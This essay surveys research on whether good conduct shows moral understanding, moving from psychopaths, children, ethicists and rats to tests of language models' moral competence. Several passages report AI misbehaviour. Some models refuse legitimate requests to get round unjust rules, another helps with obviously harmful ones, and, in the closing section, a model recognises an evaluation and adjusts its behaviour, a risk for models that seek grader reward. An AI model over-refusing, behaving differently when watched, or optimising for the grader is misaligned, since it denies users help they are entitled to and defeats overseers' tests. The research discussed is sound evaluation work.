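Some people also seem to have learned how sorry people talk without feeling sorry. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described a patient with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. The patient could repeat the right words and say that he understood, but had no way of noticing that he didn't. Sackris recounts in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that Cleckley compared him to a colour-blind man.

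Unlike zombies, psychopaths exist, so psychologists can test what they know about right and wrong. Psychopaths would refute the equivalence hypothesis only if they reliably did the right thing without understanding why, but most of those in these studies are in custody for serious crimes. A murderer who understood morality perfectly would instead count, like the amoralist, against the converse claim that anyone who understands morality acts rightly, and against the strict constitutive reading.

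### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

The best-known test comes from research on children. According to Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventions. One five-year-old boy told him that hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it hurts people, but that a child could go naked on a warm day if the school had no rule against it. Similarly, most people would say that a ward manager could let carers stop wearing uniforms but could not make it all right to slap a patient.

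In 1995, the psychologist R. J. R. Blair tried the test on ten psychopaths in a treatment facility. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, list the eight stories he used. In the four moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and another turns his back on the teacher. The questions about each story were roughly these:

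- Is it OK to do this?
- How bad is it, from 1 to 10?
- Why is it bad?
- Would it be OK if the teacher said that anybody could do it?

Six of the ten psychopaths failed to draw the distinction as other people do. The group was also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why something was bad. Blair thought that psychopaths lack the empathy through which people normally learn to see suffering as a reason in itself. If so, they would see no difference between breaking a rule about hitting and breaking a rule about talking.

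However, the six men made the opposite mistake from the one this explanation predicts. Someone who thinks hitting is wrong only because a rule forbids it should say that it is all right if the teacher allows it. Instead, the men said that even talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed because they hoped for release. But a man who says that both are wrong even with the teacher's permission gets the same score whether he sees no moral difference between hitting and talking or sees one and hides it to make a good impression.

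### Why a different format gave a different result

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the format to remove this problem. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), they report testing 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the offenders that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asked them to identify those acts, so a prisoner could no longer look virtuous by condemning everything. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest, and the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

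Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new format also made the task easier. The offenders knew how many acts belonged in each group, and they had to judge what normal people would think was wrong, not what they themselves thought. An anthropologist can predict which acts a tribe will condemn without sharing its morality, and a psychopath might classify the acts in the same way. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, as he would expect if people were working out how others use moral words. However, offenders who scored higher on the emotional features of psychopathy did worse.

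Each experiment has its own weakness. Blair's format gave prisoners a reason to hide what they knew, while the forced choice in the second experiment let them do well by knowing other people's opinions. A new carer, for example, might predict that her colleagues will condemn gossip about patients before she sees anything wrong with it herself. We can't learn much about moral understanding from either format unless the psychopaths' explanations are also good. Blair's finding that they seldom mentioned the victim is therefore more relevant than their answers about the teacher, though it comes from the same ten men.

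*Beyond Trolleyology* reports a study of American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits. Researchers gave them moral dilemmas and asked some whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more of these traits differ both in their own moral standards and in their understanding of other people's.

Dolan and Fullam gave Blair's original stories to 115 male offenders aged 13 to 18 in the north-west of England, divided into groups with high, medium and low psychopathy scores. Under the normal rules, all three groups distinguished moral from conventional wrongs about equally well. When the teacher allowed the acts, the high group distinguished them less than the medium group did. This is weak evidence for an effect of psychopathy, since such an effect should have shown up more clearly against the low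 group.

The boys with high scores also tended to call both kinds of act more permissible, whereas the adults in Blair's study had called everything forbidden. This may be because Dolan and Fullam kept the boys' answers from the detention staff, so the boys had less to gain by sounding strict.

Even a clear failure on the test would not prove that someone did not understand morality. Levy points out that a boxer can waive his right not to be punched, although the rule against punching people is a moral one. A religious believer who thinks that every moral rule depends on God's authority might fail some versions of the test and still understand very well why cruelty is wrong.

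### Do psychopaths know right from wrong and not care?

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser instead used 21 dilemmas about harming someone, usually to save others. The participants, all men in the Netherlands, were 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no convictions. Some of the harms were indirect, such as flipping a switch that sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five, and others were physical, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to cause the indirect harms, and the groups did not differ significantly.

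The title claims more than this result can support. With groups of 14 and 35, a study would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. On four of the dilemmas about saving others, the psychopaths endorsed the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups, but with so few men this could have been chance. Another problem is that the participants were asked "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it wrong?", and people can answer those questions differently. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with high levels of these traits differed from others on the first question but not on the second.

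A larger review also suggests that psychopaths' verdicts are fairly ordinary. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. An "unusual" answer to a dilemma meant being willing to harm one person to save several, which many philosophers would call correct. The analysis didn't include the question about the teacher.

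Sackris cites a 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, which covers 25 years of research and finds psychopaths "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgements. He also claims that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. That is too strong, because Dolan and Fullam call their study a partial replication, and Cima and colleagues did not use Blair's task.

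He also argues that psychopaths could not have lost moral judgement alone, because people judge moral questions with the same general abilities they use for other questions. That may be how people judge, but a general ability can still fail in one area if it lacks the right information. A colour-blind man has nothing wrong with his judgement, yet he can't tell a red apple from a green one by looking. If Cleckley was right, a psychopath might reason as well as anyone and still miss what makes cruelty bad.

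Levy thinks psychopaths miss something of this kind because they have trouble with mental time travel, which is remembering one's own past and imagining one's own future. He argues that they therefore don't fully grasp what a person is or what is distinctive about harming one. A psychopath might know that the carer was wrong to go to the concert but not appreciate what it meant to the patient to have planned his Thursday around her. Asking the psychopath whether it is wrong to break promises would not reveal this gap in understanding.

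Psychopaths may therefore be real amoralists, or they may only have learned which acts other people condemn. Neither possibility would refute the hypothesis. The second helps its defenders somewhat, because if people can learn to give the right verdicts without understanding them, it makes sense to look at what they do as well.

### Verdicts without reasons

Ordinary people may also give verdicts they can't explain. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told about thirty American students a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only a fifth of the students said this was all right. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many eventually said they couldn't explain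 why it was wrong but were still sure that it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions, with the reasons added afterwards.

In 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argued that the students had good reasons, which the interviewer had wrongly dismissed. In their own experiments, many participants did not believe that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that incest was wrong in itself. After the researchers excluded everyone who held either view and checked the rest for inconsistent answers, only one participant in 53 was clearly dumbfounded.

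Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that ticking a reason on a list does not show that someone's judgement depends on it. They excluded only participants who had also mentioned the reason unprompted and, in two of their studies, applied it consistently to other cases. By this standard, they again found people who condemned the siblings and admitted that they had no reason.

These studies bear on the version of the hypothesis that requires an agent to give the right reasons. If dumbfounding is real, somebody could reach the right verdicts without being able to explain them. But the story is an odd test, because the researchers deliberately removed the usual reasons against incest. If no reasons are left, the verdict may be mistaken, and then nobody could explain why it is right. The studies also provide little evidence about everyday morality. A student who cannot justify her verdict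 about the siblings can probably explain why it is wrong to read her flatmate's letters.

It isn't always clear what counts as having no reason. Suppose someone asks a carer why she should keep a promise to a patient who has forgotten it, when nobody would be disappointed if she broke it. She might say "because I promised" and find nothing to add. An interviewer could record that she was dumbfounded, but a philosopher might think she had given the only reason there is.

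### Reasons without better conduct

Ethics professors, by contrast, explain right and wrong for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors, comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with academics in other fields. They asked about giving to charity, voting, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother, among other things. For some questions they also checked what people did, for instance by looking up voting records or sending emails that appeared to come from students. Their results, published in 2014, showed that the ethicists did not behave clearly better than the others on any issue.

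The gap between opinion and conduct was clearest on eating meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, against 45 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that obscure modern books on ethics were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books, though he could not tell who had taken them.

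Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again the ethicists behaved much like the other professors, except that they reported eating less meat. A later experiment by Schwitzgebel and two colleagues suggests that moral arguments can sometimes change what people do. They assigned 1,332 students to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The share of larger campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students in the classes on meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among those in the classes on charitable giving.

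This research mainly counts against the converse of the hypothesis, because it suggests that people can become better at explaining what is right without doing it more often. It also shows that even if good conduct is evidence that somebody has some moral understanding, it may not be evidence of how much they have. If the ethicists do understand better than chemists why it is wrong to eat meat, nobody could have found this out by comparing what the two groups ordered in a canteen.

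But the ethicists may not understand morality any better than the chemists. Sliwa's philosophers reasoned very well about fairness but failed to notice unfair treatment in front of them. Similarly, a professor could know every argument about duties to parents and not realise that his mother was lonely.

### Babies who reach for the helper

Babies can't explain anything, so any preference they have for helpful behaviour can't depend on stating principles. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested for such a preference in 2007 with a puppet show. A wooden shape with eyes tried to climb a hill, and one character pushed it up while another pushed it back down. When the babies were then offered both characters, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

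Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. In the original show, the climber bounced happily when it reached the top, so the babies might have liked the helper because they associated it with the bouncing. When the researchers made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin answered that the climber in these shows had not looked up the hill, so the babies may not have realised it wanted to reach the top.

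The disagreement became less pressing when a much larger study failed to find the preference. The ManyBabies project, in which laboratories run the same experiment, analysed results from 567 babies at 37 laboratories. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49 per cent chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance. The preference may be weaker than the early studies suggested, develop later, or not exist.

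Even the original result would not have tested the equivalence hypothesis, because reaching for a toy is not a morally relevant action and a baby who prefers helpers may never have helped anyone. At most, it would have shown that people start to favour the right side before they can understand why it is right.

### Rats that open the door

Rats can learn to free a trapped cagemate without being trained to do it. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) put one rat in an arena where its cagemate was shut in a narrow plastic tube with a door that only the free rat could open. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 whose tube was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate, the rats opened both and usually left some chocolate for their cagemates.

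The rats that opened the door may just have wanted company, rather than felt sorry for the trapped rats. In the original experiment, rats kept opening the door even when it let the other rat out into a separate compartment, but by then they had already learned that opening it brought them a companion. Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats were much less inclined to open the door if it had led to a separate compartment from the start.

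Another possibility is that rats free a trapped cagemate to stop its distress, which is unpleasant to be near. Bartal and others later gave free rats a drug that reduces anxiety. These rats still opened a tube to get chocolate, but they tended not to free their cagemates. This is evidence that the rats' own distress plays a part in the rescue, since curiosity about doors wouldn't explain the drug's effect. The experiment doesn't show whether they want to help the other rat or only to feel better themselves.

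The rats are also selective. In another study by Bartal's group, white rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of a black-and-white strain, unless they had lived with a black-and-white rat. White rats that had grown up among black-and-white rats freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. A person who rescued only the kind of people she had grown up with would not count as reliably doing right. Neither do the rats, so their lack of moral understanding is no evidence against the hypothesis. Their behavior is better evidence that an animal needs very little understanding to perform a single kind of helpful act, even repeatedly.

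### Acting for moral reasons without being responsible

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that if some animals care about one another, they can act for moral reasons. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he adds a third category, moral subjects, to the usual division between moral patients, whose interests matter morally, and moral agents, who are responsible for what they do. A moral subject is at least sometimes moved to act by moral considerations. Rowlands argues that an animal can be a moral subject without being a moral agent.

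Many philosophers deny that animals can have moral motives, because animals can't step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. They assume that such reflection gives people control over their motives, and that a motive can't be moral without that control. Rowlands replies that reflection is just more mental activity. If an impulse can move me without my control, so can my thoughts about it, and it is a mystery how adding them would give me control.

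Rowlands requires a reliable sensitivity to what makes situations good or bad, rather than reflection. Suppose a dog is distressed by another creature's suffering and tries to comfort it. If the dog's distress reliably responds to the suffering, and not to something that merely tends to accompany it, the dog is moved by a fact that is a reason to help. It needn't have the concept of a reason or be able to say what it is doing. Rowlands still wouldn't blame the dog if it walked away, because he thinks responsibility depends on how well a being understands and can assess what it does.

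This resembles Arpaly's view of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim for the right reason without seeing that helping him is right. But Huck can talk about Jim and might come to understand what he has done, while the dog never will. If Rowlands is right, one can act for a moral reason without moral understanding. Defenders of the hypothesis then can't establish understanding just by ruling out selfish motives.

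One could also object that Rowlands counts too much as moral motivation. A thermostat responds reliably to cold, but nobody thinks it acts for reasons. Rowlands can answer that the dog's response is an emotion directed at another creature's suffering. That is a real difference, but it makes his argument depend on what animals feel, which the experiments with rats show is hard to find out.

Suppose a hospital keeps a gentle old dog that lies down beside crying patients and has never bitten anyone. For years, it has done the right thing in every situation it has met, and it would have done so in any other it was likely to meet. If the hypothesis covers only the situations an agent is likely to face, the dog seems to meet its standard for moral understanding, although it has no idea why comfort matters. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the dog's life is too simple for its good conduct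 to count. Nobody tells it a secret or asks it to choose between two patients, and it can't make a promise or be tempted to break one. But to give this answer, the defender must choose the situations by what morality can demand rather than by what the agent is likely to face.

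## Which tests of behaviour separate understanding from imitation?

A supervisor can test a new carer by telling them a secret, but nobody can test the old dog that way. Researchers can put a language model in almost any situation they can describe. A situation, however difficult, is a good test only if an agent with moral understanding would probably handle it well and an imitator probably wouldn't.

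### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose that 95 per cent of agents that understand morality would pass a certain test, and so would 90 per cent of imitators. A pass then multiplies the odds that an agent understands by 95/90, or about 1.06. If 80 per cent of those that understand and 10 per cent of imitators would pass a stricter test, a pass multiplies the odds by eight. Starting from even odds, the results would be:

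| Test | Pass rate with understanding | Pass rate of imitators | Odds of understanding after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 19 to 18 | 1 to 2 |
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 2 to 9 |

An agent would have to pass 39 easy tests to raise the odds that it understands by as much as passing one strict test would. This assumes the passes are independent, but an imitator may pass all 39 with one trick. The easy test is more useful when an agent fails it, since a failure halves the odds. However, one in five agents that understand would fail the strict test.

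Even a long run of successes does not rule out failure. If an agent makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, because an agent that failed more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect run (0.997^1,000 is about 0.05). That still allows about 3,000 mistakes in a million decisions. The estimate also applies only to situations like those in the trials. If a carer makes no mistakes on a thousand mornings when no daughter insists on a wash, we still know very little about whether the carer would wash an unwilling man when his daughter insisted.

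Nobody knows how often agents that understand morality pass a given test of moral understanding, or how often imitators do, because there is no agreed group of either. Researchers can get a rough idea by giving the test to ordinary people, most of whom presumably understand something, and to a system that presumably understands very little, such as a tiny language model. If people fail or the tiny model passes, the test probably doesn't separate understanding from imitation very well.

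### The facsimile problem

In their roadmap, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues explain why such tests are hard to design for language models. The facsimile problem is that a model that seems to reason morally might only be giving people the answer they like to hear, or repeating an answer from its training data, much as the carer might copy out one of Appiah's columns.

Most of the famous cases are poor tests because a model can answer them from memory. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the roadmap's co-author Joshua May, models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard dilemmas and what experts wrote about them. Haidt's story of the brother and sister may still reveal something about a student who has never heard it, but a language model has probably read both the story and the dispute that followed. Haas and colleagues therefore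 want new questions that will mislead a model if it relies on their resemblance to familiar cases. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. A model that only imitates might react to the family relationships and condemn this as incest, although artificial insemination doesn't require relatives to have sex.

The researchers also want testers to repeat each question in different words and formats. They cite a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a short reply. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. A person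 who thought Case 1 was morally worse would hardly change her mind because it was relabelled "(A)".

Haas and colleagues call their next challenge moral multidimensionality, meaning that what is right depends on many features of a situation. Lying to your husband is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party for him, and the day of the week makes no difference. They propose varying the morally relevant and irrelevant details of a question to see which ones change a model's answer. Trick questions mainly expose imitation, whereas this method can also provide positive evidence of competence.

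For example, a tester could describe a patient who refuses to be washed, then change one detail at a time. The answer should stay the same if the patient's name is Harold or it is raining. It should probably change if he is confused and has spilled bleach on his arm. The test needs both kinds of change because an agent that always recommends respecting the refusal would handle the first kind correctly but miss the second. Even an agent that gets every version right might not see why the relevant details matter, but if the versions are new to it, its success is harder to explain without that understanding.

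Moral standards also vary between cultures and fields, a remaining challenge that the researchers don't think a clever question can solve. They suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a joint worldwide effort. Until then, testers can stick to cases on which reasonable people agree, or accept several verdicts and judge how well the agent supports the one it gives. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

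Few earlier tests met these demands. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Sixty-six used fixed sets of cases, which later models may have read during training, and 52 compared the models' answers with supposedly correct ones. Only 28 checked whether a model's judgements were consistent. Three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information, and one made it find the relevant facts in an unedited stream of events.

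### Finding what matters

The wording of a written dilemma usually points out the moral problem. A reader told that a patient "refuses" a wash already knows where the problem lies. A carer on a ward has to notice that a man has pulled up his blanket while the radio is playing and somebody else is asking about lunch. An imitator that relies on words like "refuses" should do worse without them.

Kilov and colleagues tested six models in 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. They began with twelve short dilemmas from published research. The models and some members of the public had to say what mattered in each case, how much it mattered, why, what followed, and what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. Four of the six models beat the public at identifying what mattered,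 and none did significantly worse than the public on any of the five questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers used twelve unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did worse than the public at identifying what mattered, while the other three models did about as well as the public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. The researchers' estimates imply that its chance of beating a member of the public in a comparison fell from about 53 per cent to about 41 per cent.

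We would expect this result if some of the models had been relying on cues, but the new cases were unfamiliar as well as noisy, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than the public. Perhaps ordinary people are already good at noticing what matters, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise a better answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

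In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to distract models with emotional rather than factual material. They collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant. A model might read that it had noticed a foul smell and later come across a hit-and-run victim, whom it could help or ignore. In clear-cut cases like this one, the unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action.

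However, neutral texts caused much of the same drop. The unpleasant texts lowered the figure by at most 9 points more than the neutral ones for any model, so Llama's drop seems to have come mostly from having extra text in front of the question. Three of the four models given the texts were very small, with three or four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The effects on GPT-4.1, a much more capable model from 2025, were smaller.

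Distractions affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. If many people who understand morality would also do worse after a bad smell, then a similar decline in a model is weak evidence that it is an imitator.

Later work from the same group as the 2025 experiments reached the opposite conclusion about noise. Lazar's 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a test with 1,000 new cases. His team asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, and then buried the case in irrelevant detail, put it in the middle of a chat transcript, or added distractors from Shaw and colleagues' study. The models listed much the same features as before.

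The two results are compatible, because Shaw and colleagues looked at which action a model chose, while Lazar's team looked at which features it listed. A carer in a bad mood might tell you exactly what a patient needs and still snap at him. Lazar admits that his test may be too easy. As evidence that it isn't, he notes that a model with only half a billion parameters did very badly on the noisy cases. But a model that small may have trouble following a long text, so its failure doesn't show that a more capable imitator would fail too.

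### Judging the reasons

A test can also look at how well an agent argues. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built such a test, *MoReBench* (2025), from moral dilemmas, each with a list of what a good analysis should contain. Philosophers wrote the lists, and one language model checks another's analysis against them point by point. For a dilemma about a patient who refuses treatment, one point might be that the analysis considers whether he understands what he is refusing. In an announcement of the project, also titled *MoReBench* (2026), Handoko, Siegel and Lee say the question is whether a model's decisions reflect coherent moral reasoning or "surface-level compliance".

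*Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature summary by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, describes a test with 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 scoring criteria. On average, models satisfied 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning. This pattern looks like imitation, since it is easier to learn which advice gives offence than how to argue.

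In June 2026, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar replied in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had listed everything an analysis should cover, while the models had only written an analysis, and nobody puts every relevant point into one answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write lists as well, their scores rose:

| Models | Experts' points in the models' own analyses | Experts' points in the models' lists |
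|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 68–72% | 84–89% |
| Four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 54–58% | 81–86% |

The leading models could therefore identify most of the considerations they had left out. But the small models' lists were nearly as good. A model with three billion parameters listed 81 per cent of what the experts listed, so listing considerations probably takes little understanding, and a high score is weak evidence of it. The written analyses separated the leading models from the small ones by about ten points or more, so they may be the better test of understanding, even though the lists are a fairer comparison with the experts.

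The other half of the reply has a similar problem. Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the experts' points were too specific or combined several demands in one. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the points that broke the benchmark's own rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The rewriting affected 44 per cent of the experts' points and raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. It probably made the test fairer, but it also reduced the gap in scores between the best and worst models from 11.7 points to 7.6, and left the small Gemma 3 4B within three points of the top. On a real ward, a specific observation about a patient often distinguishes someone who understands his situation from someone who knows the general headings.

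No people have analysed these cases under the same conditions as the models, so we don't know whether a model's score of 70 is good. Experienced nurses might score 60, or they might score 95.

### Do the answers fit together?

It is fairly easy to make up a good justification for one answer, but harder to make a hundred answers fit together without some settled view of what matters. Lazar thinks that models already reason well about single cases but still need to be more coherent across cases.

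Libert and colleagues tested coherence in September 2026 with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played an assistant that had to make a decision at work. In one scenario, a confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost, and the assistant can recommend it again. Reasonable people might disagree about this, so the researchers didn't count either choice as correct. They looked for four things instead:

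| Condition | What changes | What a coherent agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Only the wording | Makes the same choice |
| Monotonicity | The stakes, such as the price of the upgrade | Keeps its choice or moves in one direction, without going back and forth |
| Decisiveness | Nothing | Makes the same choice nearly every time |
| Pareto viability | New information makes one option better for everyone, and permitted | Takes that option |

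Decisiveness, for instance, is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) across the levels of stakes, where p is the fraction of trials in which the model takes a given action. A model that acts in half the trials scores 0, one that acts in nine out of ten scores 0.64, and one that always or never acts scores 1. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four results, so a zero on any condition makes it zero.

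The models responded quite sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it cost very little, and 2 per cent of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. But changes in wording that should have been irrelevant often had a large effect. For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one scenario changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points.

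A person who understood the situation might waver if she thought both choices were equally good. It would be stranger if her choice depended on whether the customer "had declined" an offer or "had said no" to it. People are sometimes sensitive to wording too, and the researchers didn't test any, but a swing of 99 points seems hard to reconcile with a stable grasp of what matters in that case.

Passing is much weaker evidence. In a scenario about a chemical leak, Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00. According to Libert and colleagues, several smaller models did well there because they consistently did what an engineer asked, whatever the stakes, unless new information settled the matter. A simple machine following that rule would do equally well. The researchers acknowledge that training models to score highly might produce rigid rule-followers. They present coherence as a precondition for following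 any moral standard, not as proof that an agent understands one.

A firm preference can also make an agent miss the point of its own rule. In a scenario about a financial company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told a customer directly what the company did with her data, which seems admirable. In some trials it insisted on doing so even after the company's lawyers had said that its information contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. Telling her the details then no longer served the purpose of being open.

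Lazar's team used a different method, which they call ladders. They wrote sets of seven statements in which something good or bad increased step by step, and asked models to choose between each step and various unrelated statements. If saving more people is better, for example, a model should choose saving twenty at least as often as saving ten. By this measure, the best models were coherent 70 to 80 per cent of the time. A version of GLM 4.5 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant scored 10 per cent.

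The models were less coherent about subjects that this later training probably didn't cover. Lazar suggests that training may give a model a settled character only on the subjects it covers, but his team has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model could be consistent about lying and theft but have no stable view on a subject left out of its training. Testers would then learn most by asking about subjects of that kind.

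### Do the reasons match the choices?

An imitator might also learn how to justify actions separately from how to choose them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 13 models, most of them from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They gave the models six well-known dilemmas and had another model sort over 600 responses into the stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Reasoning at the lowest stages is based on punishment and self-interest, at the middle stages on social expectations and rules, and at the highest on abstract principles.

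The models appealed to abstract principles in 86 per cent of their responses, whereas most adults mainly appeal to social rules. The models also stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues think the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without developing as those reasoners do, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

These results don't establish much on their own. A moral philosopher would probably appeal to principles in all six dilemmas too, and nobody would take that as a sign that she was only imitating moral reasoning. Two arguments at the same stage can also have little else in common, as when one is about a patient's right to the truth and the other is about whom to put in a lifeboat. An artificial agent needn't have reached its understanding by passing through the stages that children do. Kasat and colleagues themselves note a possible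 circularity, since Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to say.

Their comparison of reasons with choices is more relevant. Most models' choices broadly matched their reasons, but some gave very principled arguments and made choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. But this may not be a real inconsistency, because someone at almost any stage can defend either choice in a dilemma. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons for this reason. A person might refuse to steal a drug because she fears prison or because she believes everyone must respect property, and we can't tell which from her refusal alone.

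A better test would check an agent's choice against the particular reason it gave. If a model's stated reason for telling a patient the truth is that he asked for it, a tester could describe a patient who has asked not to know. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar test for future research, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action. An imitator that has mainly learned to sound principled should get many of these wrong.

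Researchers have also compared models' general principles with their judgements about particular cases. MINT Lab reports a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in which the values that a model endorsed in the abstract explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in its judgements about concrete stories. For people, the figure was 17 to 38 per cent, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The ethicists who condemned eating meat but ate it at dinner were similarly inconsistent, though they presumably understood the arguments. A gap between principles and practice is therefore evidence of imitation only to the extent that it is wider than the gap in people who understand.

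### Knowing when a rule doesn't apply

Suppose a ward allows no visitors after eight o'clock, and a woman whose husband is dying arrives at nine. A carer who understands the reason for the rule, perhaps that patients need to sleep, will probably find a way to let her in quietly, while one who only follows the manual will send her home. Cases like this should separate understanding from rule-following fairly well, provided the tester also includes visitors whom the carer ought to turn away.

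Lazar describes a test of this kind that he designed with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali. They wrote requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception, and made sure that helping would not harm anyone. They also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok, xAI's model, distinguished them equally poorly but erred towards helping, even with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they also defended bad rules too often.

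The researchers used both bad rules and harmful requests, which showed that neither Grok nor the GPT models responded much to what made a rule worth keeping. Grok would have looked wise if tested only on the bad rules, as would the GPT models if tested only on the harmful requests.

These models may still be able to tell good rules from bad ones. Lazar blames the way developers trained them, not a lack of ability. Similarly, if a hospital threatened to dismiss any carer who made an exception, even a thoughtful carer would send the woman home. To find out whether the carer understands, we would also have to ask her what she thinks of the rule, preferably in private.

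### Changing what an agent believes about its examiner

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, just as Kant's self-interested merchant and an honest one charge the same price in a crowded shop.

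An obvious test is to tell a model that its users and the grader want different things, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised the test and then did what the users wanted, like the merchant who sees through the inspector's disguise and charges her the usual price.

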